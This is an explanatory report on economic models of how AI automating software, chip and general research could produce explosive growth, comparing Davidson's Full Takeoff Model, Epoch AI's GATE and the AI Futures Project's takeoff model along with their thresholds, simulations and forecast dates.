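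How quickly AI earns money also depends on its customers. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. A hospital or a bank may have to reorganise its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can use what a model can already do. If they are right, the slowest part of the revenue loop lies outside the AI companies, and better models will shorten it only a little.

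In the example from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs $2 an hour would be an excellent investment if it earned the $20 an hour it could. But if customers have adapted their work enough to use only one chip-hour in 20 at that price, the average chip earns $1 an hour and loses money. Building more chips would increase the loss until customers had adapted enough to use them.

80,000 Hours expects AI workers to spread faster than earlier technologies because they could fill existing jobs. Employers would then have less reorganising to do, particularly for work that people do entirely on computers. This advantage would be smaller where the law requires a qualified person or where a job depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

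Slow adoption would affect some loops more than others. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else, and a few chip designers can adopt it almost as quickly, as AMD has done. Software and chip designs could therefore improve rapidly while revenue lagged behind. Investors might cover the shortfall if they saw enough progress inside the AI companies. If they did not, the companies would have to keep using roughly the chips they already had, and further acceleration would depend mostly on software.

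## The automation threshold for explosive growth

As long as money for chips keeps flowing, better software, better chips and higher output all add to the supply of AI labour, so no single loop needs to be strong enough on its own. Davidson and colleagues calculate how much of each kind of work AI must do before the loops together produce explosive growth. They published the result as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics organisation, under the title *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

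### Two loops that are too weak alone

Suppose 1% more AI labour eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient. The same chips then supply 0.6% more AI labour, which improves software by another 0.36%, then 0.22%, and so on. The gains shrink each round, and AI labour ends up only 2.5% higher in total. Suppose also that 1% more AI labour in chip research eventually yields 0.6% more computation per dollar. The gains from that loop would also shrink each round if it ran alone.

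When better software and better chips both add to AI labour, a 1% increase in that labour leads to a further 0.6% through software and 0.6% through chips, or 1.2% in total. The next round adds 1.44%, and the one after that 1.73%. The software response to each 1% of extra labour is still only 0.6%, but software research now also gets the additional AI researchers that better chips can run.

For any number of sectors, a matrix can hold these effects, with a row for each technology that improves and a column for each technology that helps it:

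$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.6\\0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of the matrix gives how much a 1% improvement in software or in chips improves software, and the second row gives how much it improves chips. Improvements eventually multiply by the matrix's dominant eigenvalue each round, so growth is explosive if that eigenvalue is above 1. Here it is 1.2. If each technology helped the other only half as much as it helped itself, the eigenvalue would be 0.9, and progress would fade. If neither helped the other, it would be 0.6, the same as for each loop alone.

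### The calibrated condition

Davidson and colleagues apply this to four kinds of work: software research, hardware research, general research (which raises productivity in the rest of the economy) and the production of goods and services. With α for the automated share of tasks in each, growth is explosive if

$$\alpha_{\text{software}}+5\,\alpha_{\text{hardware}}+0.53\,\alpha_{\text{general}}+\alpha_{\text{production}}>1$$

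The condition is a sum because all four sectors use the same AI labour, which grows by 1% whenever software efficiency, computation per dollar or spending on chips grows by 1%. If AI does 40% of the tasks in software research, 1% more AI labour raises research input by 0.4%. How much this improves software depends on the returns to research, r. The weights of 1 for software and 5 for hardware are values of r estimated from past progress.

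In production, 1% more AI labour raises output by α percent once investment in machines has adjusted, and spending on chips rises in proportion to output. The weight for general research is its r divided by labour's share of national income, because higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines. If labour receives 60% of income, a weight of 0.53 corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

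Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that the condition intuitively means each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

The table shows how large the automated share must be for explosive growth if it is the same in every sector AI has entered. The last column uses a hardware weight of 2 instead of 5, because the historical figure is calculated as if researchers alone produced gains that also came from laboratories and larger factories.

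| Sectors with automation | Sum of weights | Share needed | Share needed if the hardware weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% only reaches the threshold | The same |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% | 33% |
| All four | 7.53 | 13% | 22% |

If r is 1, full automation of software research brings the sum to exactly 1, so progress would continue at a steady rate without accelerating. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models, automating 53% of software research would be enough to reach the threshold of 1. With an r of 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range for a fixed stock of chips, full automation would bring the sum only halfway to the threshold.

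Fully automating production also brings the sum to exactly 1, so growth would be exponential, as in the earlier case of robots that build more robots. Fully automating general research leaves the sum short of 1, at 0.53. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2025), a review of models in which AI can do essentially all work, similarly concludes that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

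Hardware research has the most weight in the condition for explosive growth. Automating one more percent of its tasks adds as much as automating five more percent of production. Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at about ten in their column, but that figure better fits the comparison with general research. If the hardware weight is much lower than 5, the threshold rises considerably, though even a threshold of 22% is far from full automation.

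Growth also responds more strongly as the sum approaches 1. The feedback doubles the effect of an initial improvement when the sum is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when the sum is 0.9. According to the same column, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth, and automating 13% would make growth explosive.

AI did 26% of research and development at Anthropic in August 2026. If it did the same share of all software research and none of the tasks in the other three sectors, the sum would be 0.26. To reach 1, it would also have to do about 11% of the tasks in each of those sectors.

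### How soon growth would explode

In their main illustration, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, general research 0.03 and production 0.05, for a total of 1.33. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the equations reach infinity in about six years.

| Automated share | Sum | Time until the equations reach infinity |
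|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 years |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |

The sum determines whether growth explodes, but it is a poor predictor of when. Full automation of software leads to explosive growth sooner than 20% automation everywhere, although its sum is lower. This is probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy, so a feedback loop that runs mostly through software starts out faster. When the sum is just above the threshold, explosive growth can take many decades to arrive.

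In the six-year case, automating 5% of hardware research accounts for three quarters of the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. The sum would still be 1.18 with a hardware weight of 2, but it is more sensitive to r for software. If that were 0.5, the sum would be 0.83 and growth would not explode.

The model's most important omission is training compute. More chips and better software supply more AI workers, but they don't allow larger training runs that would let AI do more tasks. The shares of tasks that are automated are set outside the model. Including training would add another feedback loop and could make the threshold easier to reach, but it would also leave fewer chips to run AI workers.

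The condition has no separate term for experiment compute either, although a shortage of it could greatly reduce what extra researchers achieve. It also omits generation times, so a better chip design counts as much as better software even if the chip takes years to reach data centres. Because of these omissions, an explosion may be harder to achieve or further away than the condition implies.

### When some tasks still need people

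The 13% threshold also depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that more AI labour on the automated tasks can always make up for slow progress on the others. However, Davidson and colleagues think that bottlenecks from human tasks are an important feature of AI's effect on the economy.

If the elasticity σ is below 1, the automated share in the condition has to be replaced by AI's share of the cost of all labour in the sector, here called *s*. This is the percentage by which 1% more AI labour raises the sector's total labour input. With *X* for AI labour and *L* for human labour, it follows from

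$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{X}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

When AI labour grows and the share of tasks automated stays fixed, *s* falls towards zero. The automated tasks become so cheap that making them even cheaper hardly matters.

Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in all four sectors, σ is 0.5, and every task gets the same effort at first. AI's cost share is then also 20%, and the sum is 1.51. By the time AI labour has grown by 63%, the cost share has fallen to 13% and the sum to 1, so the acceleration stops. Once AI labour has grown tenfold, the cost share is 2.4% and the sum is 0.18. No fixed automated share below 100% can therefore produce an explosion when tasks are complements.

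Growth can keep accelerating if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. For *s* to stay constant, the ratio of human tasks to automated tasks must fall in proportion to a power of AI labour per person:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{X}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −0.5. If AI labour grows tenfold a year relative to human labour, the ratio has to fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That is a fall of 68% a year. A sector where people do half of the tasks would have to cut their share to 24% after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. The required speed varies a great deal:

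| Yearly growth of AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 47% | 37% | 14% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 68% | 32% |
| 100-fold | 96% | 90% | 54% |

A faster explosion also needs faster automation, because the more plentiful AI labour becomes, the more the remaining human tasks hold it back.

Converting time horizons to automated shares gives a rough idea of whether 68% a year is realistic for AI research. Once people do only a small share of the tasks, that share and the ratio fall at nearly the same rate. If the time horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, Tadepalli's central tail index implies a fall of about 92% a year, which is more than enough. The lowest index in the range implies 63%, which is slightly too slow. If training runs stopped growing, the figures would be 69% and 37%. Leaving training compute out of the model matters most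 here, because larger training runs account for about half the speed at which AI takes over new tasks.

These comparisons use today's growth rates, but AI labour and the automated share would both grow faster in an explosion. Tadepalli's condition for AI research accounts for this by measuring the growth of each relative to the growth of research rather than per year. It contains the same factor of 1 − σ, for the same reason.

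Chan and colleagues treat the result from Davidson and colleagues as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how strongly those tasks would limit progress. The conversion from time horizons can't provide this data, because it assumes that every task will eventually fall within AI's time horizon.

### Jones and Tonetti's case for slow acceleration

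Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that holds back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this argument for the whole US economy, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They first ask what would happen if machines did a fixed set of tasks infinitely well. If the set covers a fraction *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

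$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 0.9%. Even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain would be just 2%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, an estimated third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth.

This calculation holds the amount of work on every other task constant. If the third of GDP accounts for half of all labour, and those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48%, which is still far from explosive. However, the calculation leaves out any new technology the AI might invent, which is the main way automated research could affect growth.

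The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good for the whole economy. Computers became vastly more powerful after 2000, but the share of US business income paid to them fell from about 4.3% to 3%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Jones and Tonetti also cite an average estimate of 0.3 from a review of studies on capital and labour. This evidence doesn't apply directly to tasks inside an AI company.

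History also suggests that the automated share must keep rising. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth through 2023. Machines improved quickly, but most of the benefit came from using them for more tasks.

The data on past automation come from ChatGPT, which listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far each was automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. This uncertainty weakens the forecasts more than the general argument.

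For those forecasts, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. In the first version, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Typical business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
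| Human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Whether AI eventually does every task or 3% of tasks always need people makes little difference for 75 years. In the second version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if AI can eventually do every essential task. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

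The feedback in the second version is stronger than in any of the examples from Davidson and colleagues, but the explosion takes about 40 years, compared with six to 16 years in those examples. Weak links therefore affect when an explosion happens far more than whether one is possible, provided that AI can eventually do every task. The first version is also close to the threshold. Its long-run growth rate is 19% a year, but the model economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

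Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI takes over new tasks. Even the computer-industry version of Jones and Tonetti's model starts by automating only 4% of the remaining human tasks a year. At Anthropic, people's share of research and development fell by about a quarter in the five months to August 2026. The model's historical rates are therefore probably much too low for AI research. They may be more accurate for running a kindergarten or rewiring a building, where AI needs robots and customers need time to adopt them.

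Their model can't represent such a difference, because a single process automates both production and research. AI research therefore can't get ahead of the rest of the economy, as it does in the six-year simulation. That simulation has no weak links, so it probably gives too early a date.

In a version of Jones and Tonetti's fastest case updated by July 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

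### When AI improves at research but not at earning money

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes both training compute and the revenue that pays for it. Their version can describe either the whole economy or a single company. Three kinds of feedback must together exceed 1:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{\beta}+\varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\right)+\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{\beta}\left(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}\right)>1$$

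Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript rises when the second rises by 1%. *C* is AI capability, *A* is software efficiency, *Ȧ* is the increase in *A* per unit of time, and *Y* is revenue or economic output. *T*, *D*, *E* and *K* are training compute, data, experiment compute and running compute. As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

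The first term is the loop in which capable AI improves software, which makes AI more capable. In the second, revenue from capable AI pays for larger training runs and more data. In the third, that revenue pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the software. The formula assumes that spending on each input rises in proportion to revenue.

Suppose β is 1, 1% better software makes AI 1% more capable, and making AI 1% more capable speeds up software progress by 0.5%. The first term is then 0.5. Suppose also that 1% more training compute and data makes AI 1% more capable, and 1% more experiment and running compute speeds up software progress by 0.8%. If making AI 1% more capable raises revenue by 0.3%, the second term is 0.3, the third is 0.24, and the total is 1.04, so progress keeps accelerating. If it raises revenue by only 0.2%, the first term is still 0.5 but the total is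 0.86, and progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody has estimated this condition properly. It requires five elasticities that the software loop doesn't, and the response of revenue to capability is especially uncertain. The second term could also exceed 1 by itself. More revenue would then pay for enough training compute and data to sustain the acceleration, even if AI did no research.

Research and revenue may depend on different AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. An AI might become very good at making training code faster, which is easy to score, but barely improve at negotiating a contract or managing a hospital ward, where good data may be scarce.

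If only narrow capabilities improve, the second and third terms disappear. In the example, the total falls from 1.04 to 0.5, so better research AI no longer generates the revenue for the chips that would have kept progress accelerating. But if the software loop alone exceeds 1, algorithmic progress can keep accelerating while revenue stays flat. Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them fast enough.

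Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still extend well beyond AI research to programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar imbalance between industries. In their model, a few fully automated sectors can grow rapidly and produce data that improves them further, while too little useful data reaches the rest of the economy. Automation may be fast at first, but it takes a long time to reach almost all tasks.

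Chip design earns little from the general public but has a large weight in the condition from Davidson and colleagues. An AI that did all software research, 5% of hardware research, and nothing else would bring their sum to 1.25. Narrow AI could therefore pass the threshold, but someone would still have to pay for the new chips and wait for a factory to make them.

AI may also be good at only some parts of AI research. Suppose two necessary steps in training a model each take half of the computation, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them. Even an unlimited improvement in that step can at most double total efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then slows as the other step takes up almost all of the computation.

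Some steps also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity can become at most twice as fast. Growth spurts are most likely in work where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. New model designs are harder to test, so AI may speed them up less.

A narrow acceleration could still turn into a broad one. An AI that searches only for better benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they work. Models could then learn skills for which little data exists, and those skills could start to bring in revenue.

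## Simulations of the whole transition

The condition from Davidson and colleagues doesn't give a date for an explosion, and it leaves out training runs. Three models include those runs and simulate the feedback loops over time: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025), and a model the AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025. They differ most in how they set spending on chips. Davidson's model uses fixed rules, GATE has a far-sighted planner choose it, and the AI Futures Project's model takes its modeled company's future compute from an outside forecast.

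### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The core of Davidson's model is three equations, one each for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each equation combines people, equipment and AI labour. Population and general productivity follow preset paths, and the model calculates everything else one step at a time:

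1. It multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that compute into the share of tasks AI can do.
3. It checks whether there is enough running compute to replace the people who do those tasks.
4. It puts AI to work on the automated tasks in all three sectors and moves people to the remaining tasks.
5. It works out how much this labour improves software and chips, and how much more money the larger economy spends on chips. The next step starts from the new values.

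Suppose the largest run has reached 10³² operations, so AI can do 20% of economic tasks and perhaps 40% of research tasks. Davidson guesses that research would then go about 1.8 times as fast. On the report's figures, human effort alone would improve software by about 36% a year and computation per dollar by 26%, and spending would also grow by 26%. The largest run would grow 2.2-fold in a year without AI's help and 3.3-fold with it, so AI could then do roughly 29% of economic tasks instead of 26%. The difference is small at first, but the following year starts with more automation, which speeds up research further.

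AI labour can't raise output without limit, because some tasks in each sector need equipment, which in software research means compute for experiments. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour on every cognitive task, with no new equipment, would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

The compute needed to run AI is rarely a limit in this model. Davidson assumes that training an AI that can do every task takes 10³⁶ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁶ operations a second. A cluster that finishes the training run in about four months could then run about 10 trillion copies. If training took 10²⁸ operations and running a copy took the same compute as before, the same calculation would give only 100,000 copies. That is close to the earlier estimate for a present-day cluster, so running compute may be a tighter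 limit than the model implies.

### The jump in investment

Davidson expected companies and governments to invest far more once they saw what AI was worth, which the report calls "waking up". In the model, this happens when AI can readily do 6% of economic tasks, though a footnote gives the figure as 3%. From then on, spending on people and equipment for hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. The share of compute that runs AI software researchers rises quickly to about 20%.

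The model sets this spending without comparing costs with returns, and Davidson calls the assumptions behind it "hacky". They also interact badly with the rule that spaces out the training requirements of different tasks. If the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training compute than Davidson assumed and the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same, the rule makes the easiest tasks easier, so investment jumps about two and a half years sooner.

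### Three years from 20% to 100%

Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's contribution to research and output, gave about eight years for the move from 20% to 100% automation. The full model includes more delays, which lengthen this to 12 years. Adding AI's contribution shortens it to about five.

A short calculation shows where most of this speed-up comes from. Let *x* be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose it would fall at a constant rate without AI's help. If people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, research goes 1/*x* times as fast. Crossing the stretch from *x* = 0.8 to *x* = 0 then takes

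$$\int_0^{0.8}x\,dx=0.32$$

units of time instead of 0.8, so it is 2.5 times as fast. The simulations gave about the same ratio. Most of the time goes into the early part of the transition, when AI helps least. The second half of the distance takes only a quarter of the total time.

To account for uncertainty, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. He redrew any set of assumptions under which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research in the field. This removed many of the widest gaps in training requirements and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The median transition took 2.9 years, with one simulation in ten finishing within 0.8 years and one in ten taking more than 12.5. The median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043. The model's documentation instead gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045.

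These durations are based on what AI could readily do across the whole economy, so actual use could lag behind. For research tasks alone, the median is 4.3 years, because AI could readily do 20% of them earlier.

Davidson combined the model's results with his own judgment to estimate how long the transition would take. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, he gave a 25% chance that it would take less than a year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. A sudden jump in capability could make it faster than the model allows, and delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new work could make it slower.

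### What changes the result most

Davidson varied one assumption at a time and found that the training compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap. The penalty for parallel work and the returns to software research came next. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents the results, calls this test superficial.

If full automation needs less training compute, it comes sooner and the transition to it is shorter. The transition has to start beyond what AI can already do, so a lower requirement for full automation limits how much more compute the transition can take. Companies would also still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, and could get much of that extra compute just by raising the share. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the median date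 of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the transition shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7.

The penalty for parallel work is the exponent λ from the growth equation, which Davidson set at 0.7. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 1.6 times at that value, but only 1.07 times if λ is 0.1. Lowering λ to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the online model's best-guess settings, and by only about two years under its aggressive settings. Five years is a modest delay for such an extreme assumption, probably because companies can keep buying chips for larger training runs even when extra researchers add little.

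Davidson also found that, for a given training requirement, a slower transition brings full automation forward, because early AI has longer to help. This holds in the model, where each assumption can change separately, but it may not hold in reality. A shortage of good data, for example, could slow the transition but also reduce what early AI contributes to research and discourage investors, so that full automation would come later.

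### GATE's far-sighted planner

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, calculates investment instead of assuming a sudden jump. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. It chooses these divisions to give a typical household the best possible consumption over its lifetime, with less weight on later years. This is close to a market of investors with perfect foresight, except that the planner also counts benefits that private investors could not collect.

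Spending adds chips to the world's stock, about 30% of which wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Costs rise steeply if the planner expands the stock quickly. Better hardware improves only new chips, while better software also improves those already in use. Compute that the planner assigns to training adds to a single continuous training run, whose size determines the automated share. The rest of the compute runs AI workers, which produce goods and services alongside people. Part of that output pays for further investment.

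GATE also allows some running compute to stand in for training compute. If a task needs a larger training run than anyone has done, AI can still perform it by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers:

$$\text{running cost}=\text{minimum cost}\times\left(\frac{\text{training compute needed}}{\text{training compute available}}\right)^{m}$$

The exponent *m* is between 1 and 2. If it is 2, a task that needs ten times more training compute than is available takes 100 times the minimum compute to run. Once the training run has grown tenfold, the same chips can do 100 times as much of that work. A larger training run can therefore increase how much work AI does as well as which tasks it can do, though the amount increases only for tasks that were at the edge of what AI could do. Extra running compute can make up for a shortfall in training compute of at most a few orders of magnitude.

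The research equations take money as their input, and a dollar buys the same amount of research whether people or AI do the work. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the world richer. The equations leave out the loop, central to most accounts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers improve the software they run on.

### What GATE gives, and why its makers doubt it

GATE nevertheless produces very fast growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the world economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

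This is surprising, because GATE uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, so the tasks still done by humans limit output. With 30% of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise the economy's total labour input only about 2.5-fold. At 40%, the limit is about 3.7-fold. The economy grows quickly because the automated share keeps rising, and each increase raises the limit. If automation stopped at 30%, growth would soon slow again.

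The planner invests enormous sums long before AI earns much, because workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do most of their work. Automating that work even a year sooner would be worth trillions of dollars. Potlogea and Ho found that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest cloud companies made about $380 billion in capital investments that year, not all of it for AI.

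Potlogea and Ho tried making the model's assumptions more conservative. They reduced the returns investors expect from research, added a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and assumed that people couldn't change jobs when AI took over their work. With all three changes, the economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. The changes to research returns and investors' beliefs reduced the first year's investment from 24% of world output to 15%, which was still about 40 times what the cloud companies spent.

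When Epoch AI announced the model, it asked readers to treat the results as a description of how the loops behave rather than as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho call one of the default results, 23% growth in 2027, extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the planner's, though private investors keep only part of the benefits of research, may fear regulation or taxes, and don't know the future. In the model, AI can also replace people in physical work without robots, which makes automation look more profitable than it is.

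The economist Ben Golub, an outside reviewer, objected that the model keeps the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work constant, although an AI that starts as an assistant may later do its user's job or supervise it. He also found the tradeoff between compute for training and compute for running models hard to interpret, since larger models generally cost more per token and would have to solve problems in far fewer tokens to be cheaper overall.

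In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He also noted that it leaves out the compute used for experiments, although he thinks companies use more compute for research than for training or useful work. Even GATE's fast scenario was much slower than the transition he considered most likely. Potlogea and Ho agree that the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion, because software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%.

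Epoch AI particularly distrusts the results near full automation. In GATE, training is useful mainly because it raises the share of tasks AI can do, so the planner stops training once AI can do every task. In reality, a company whose AI matched people at everything would have good reason to train a better one. The model is therefore most useful for the years before that point, when the main question is how investment responds to partial automation.

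### Research taste in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, models a leading AI company instead of the world economy. In the first stage of its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI automates coding. In the second it automates research taste, and in the third an intelligence explosion may follow.

The coding stage ends with what the Project calls an Automated Coder. At that point, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, though the engineers might still be useful. To estimate when this happens, the Project chooses the time horizon such an AI would need and uses METR's measurements to work out how much effective training compute that horizon requires.

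More code soon stops helping if the company can't run more experiments. The next stage therefore depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning the right lessons from them. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, so it can speed up research even if the company gets no more chips.

The speed-up continues only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes ideas 1.2 times as hard to find. Research then speeds up by 8% with every doubling if the doubling also makes AI's experiments 1.3 times as valuable, but slows down by 8% if it makes them only 1.1 times as valuable. A similar comparison determines whether r is above 1, but here AI researchers get better rather than more numerous.

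The evidence on research taste is mixed. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, the leading models' savings in experiment compute grew much faster than the quality of their final results. The AI Futures model would give a very fast explosion if taste improved as fast as the compute savings, and a much weaker one if it improved only as fast as the quality of the results.

The model takes the company's compute for training, experiments and running AI from an outside forecast. In the model, AI can make better use of those chips, but it doesn't design better ones or earn the money to buy more. This omission matters little if the explosion happens within a year or two, because new factories would arrive too late to affect it. It matters more if software progress slows, because better chips and more revenue could then speed it up again.

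The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the new forecast depends heavily on whether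 that estimate is right and the speed-up lasts.

### The three models side by side

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | World economy and AI research | World economy | A leading AI company |
| Larger training runs let AI do more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI labour improves software | Yes | Only by raising output | Yes, and better taste adds to it |
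| AI labour improves chips | Yes | Only by raising output | No |
| AI's output pays for more chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who divides the compute | Fixed rules and ceilings | The planner, between training and running | An outside forecast |
| Experiment compute | Limits software research | Left out | Limits software research |
| Assumption with the most influence | Training compute needed for full automation | How well investors foresee AI's value | The horizon needed to automate coding, then how fast taste improves |

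The models' results differ partly because they forecast different outcomes. A company could automate its own research in 2027 while most of the economy still relied on human work, so a date from the AI Futures model can't be compared directly with Davidson's 2043. GATE's growth rates are weak evidence of how fast an AI company's software could improve.

No model includes every important loop. The Full Takeoff Model comes closest but has the crudest account of investment. GATE has the most careful account of investment but leaves out AI researchers. The AI Futures model covers the research process in the most detail, but it assumes AI has no effect on how many chips the company can buy. A combined model would probably start with the fast software loop and add chips and revenue later, but it would still have the uncertainty of all three.

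All these models also link capability closely to effective compute, and neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE includes data as a separate input. If good data stays scarce for some kinds of work, full automation is further away than a single scale of effective compute implies. A new method that needed far less data could instead make the transition faster than all these models project.

### How the 2023 dates have fared

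Nobody can yet say whether Davidson's median of 2043 was right, but several of the assumptions behind it turned out too slow:

| | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency in training | Doubles every 2.2 to 2.5 years | Doubles every 6 to 9 months |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first | Doubles every 21 months |
| Effective compute of the largest run | Grows at most about 5-fold a year without AI's help | Has grown about 16-fold a year |

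Davidson chose a conservative figure for software progress and noted that faster progress would bring full automation two to five years closer. Part of the recent gain may depend on training runs getting larger, so the difference could shrink if training runs grew more slowly.

Investment also rose sooner than the model's trigger suggests. Davidson estimates that AI that can readily do 6% of economic tasks could add about $3 trillion a year to world output, but companies didn't wait for anything close to that much income before investing. The paper that Windfall Trust describes estimates that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies will roughly double to $755 billion in 2026 and reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. The trigger depends on what AI could do rather than what it earns, so it may already have been met, but a gradual rise in spending fits the record better than a single jump.

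In 2023, Davidson thought AI was unlikely to be able to do all cognitive work by 2030. He has since written that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. His simulations with lower training requirements, which put full automation of cognitive work at 2034, now look more plausible than the main set, but even they gave only about a 10% chance of that by 2027.

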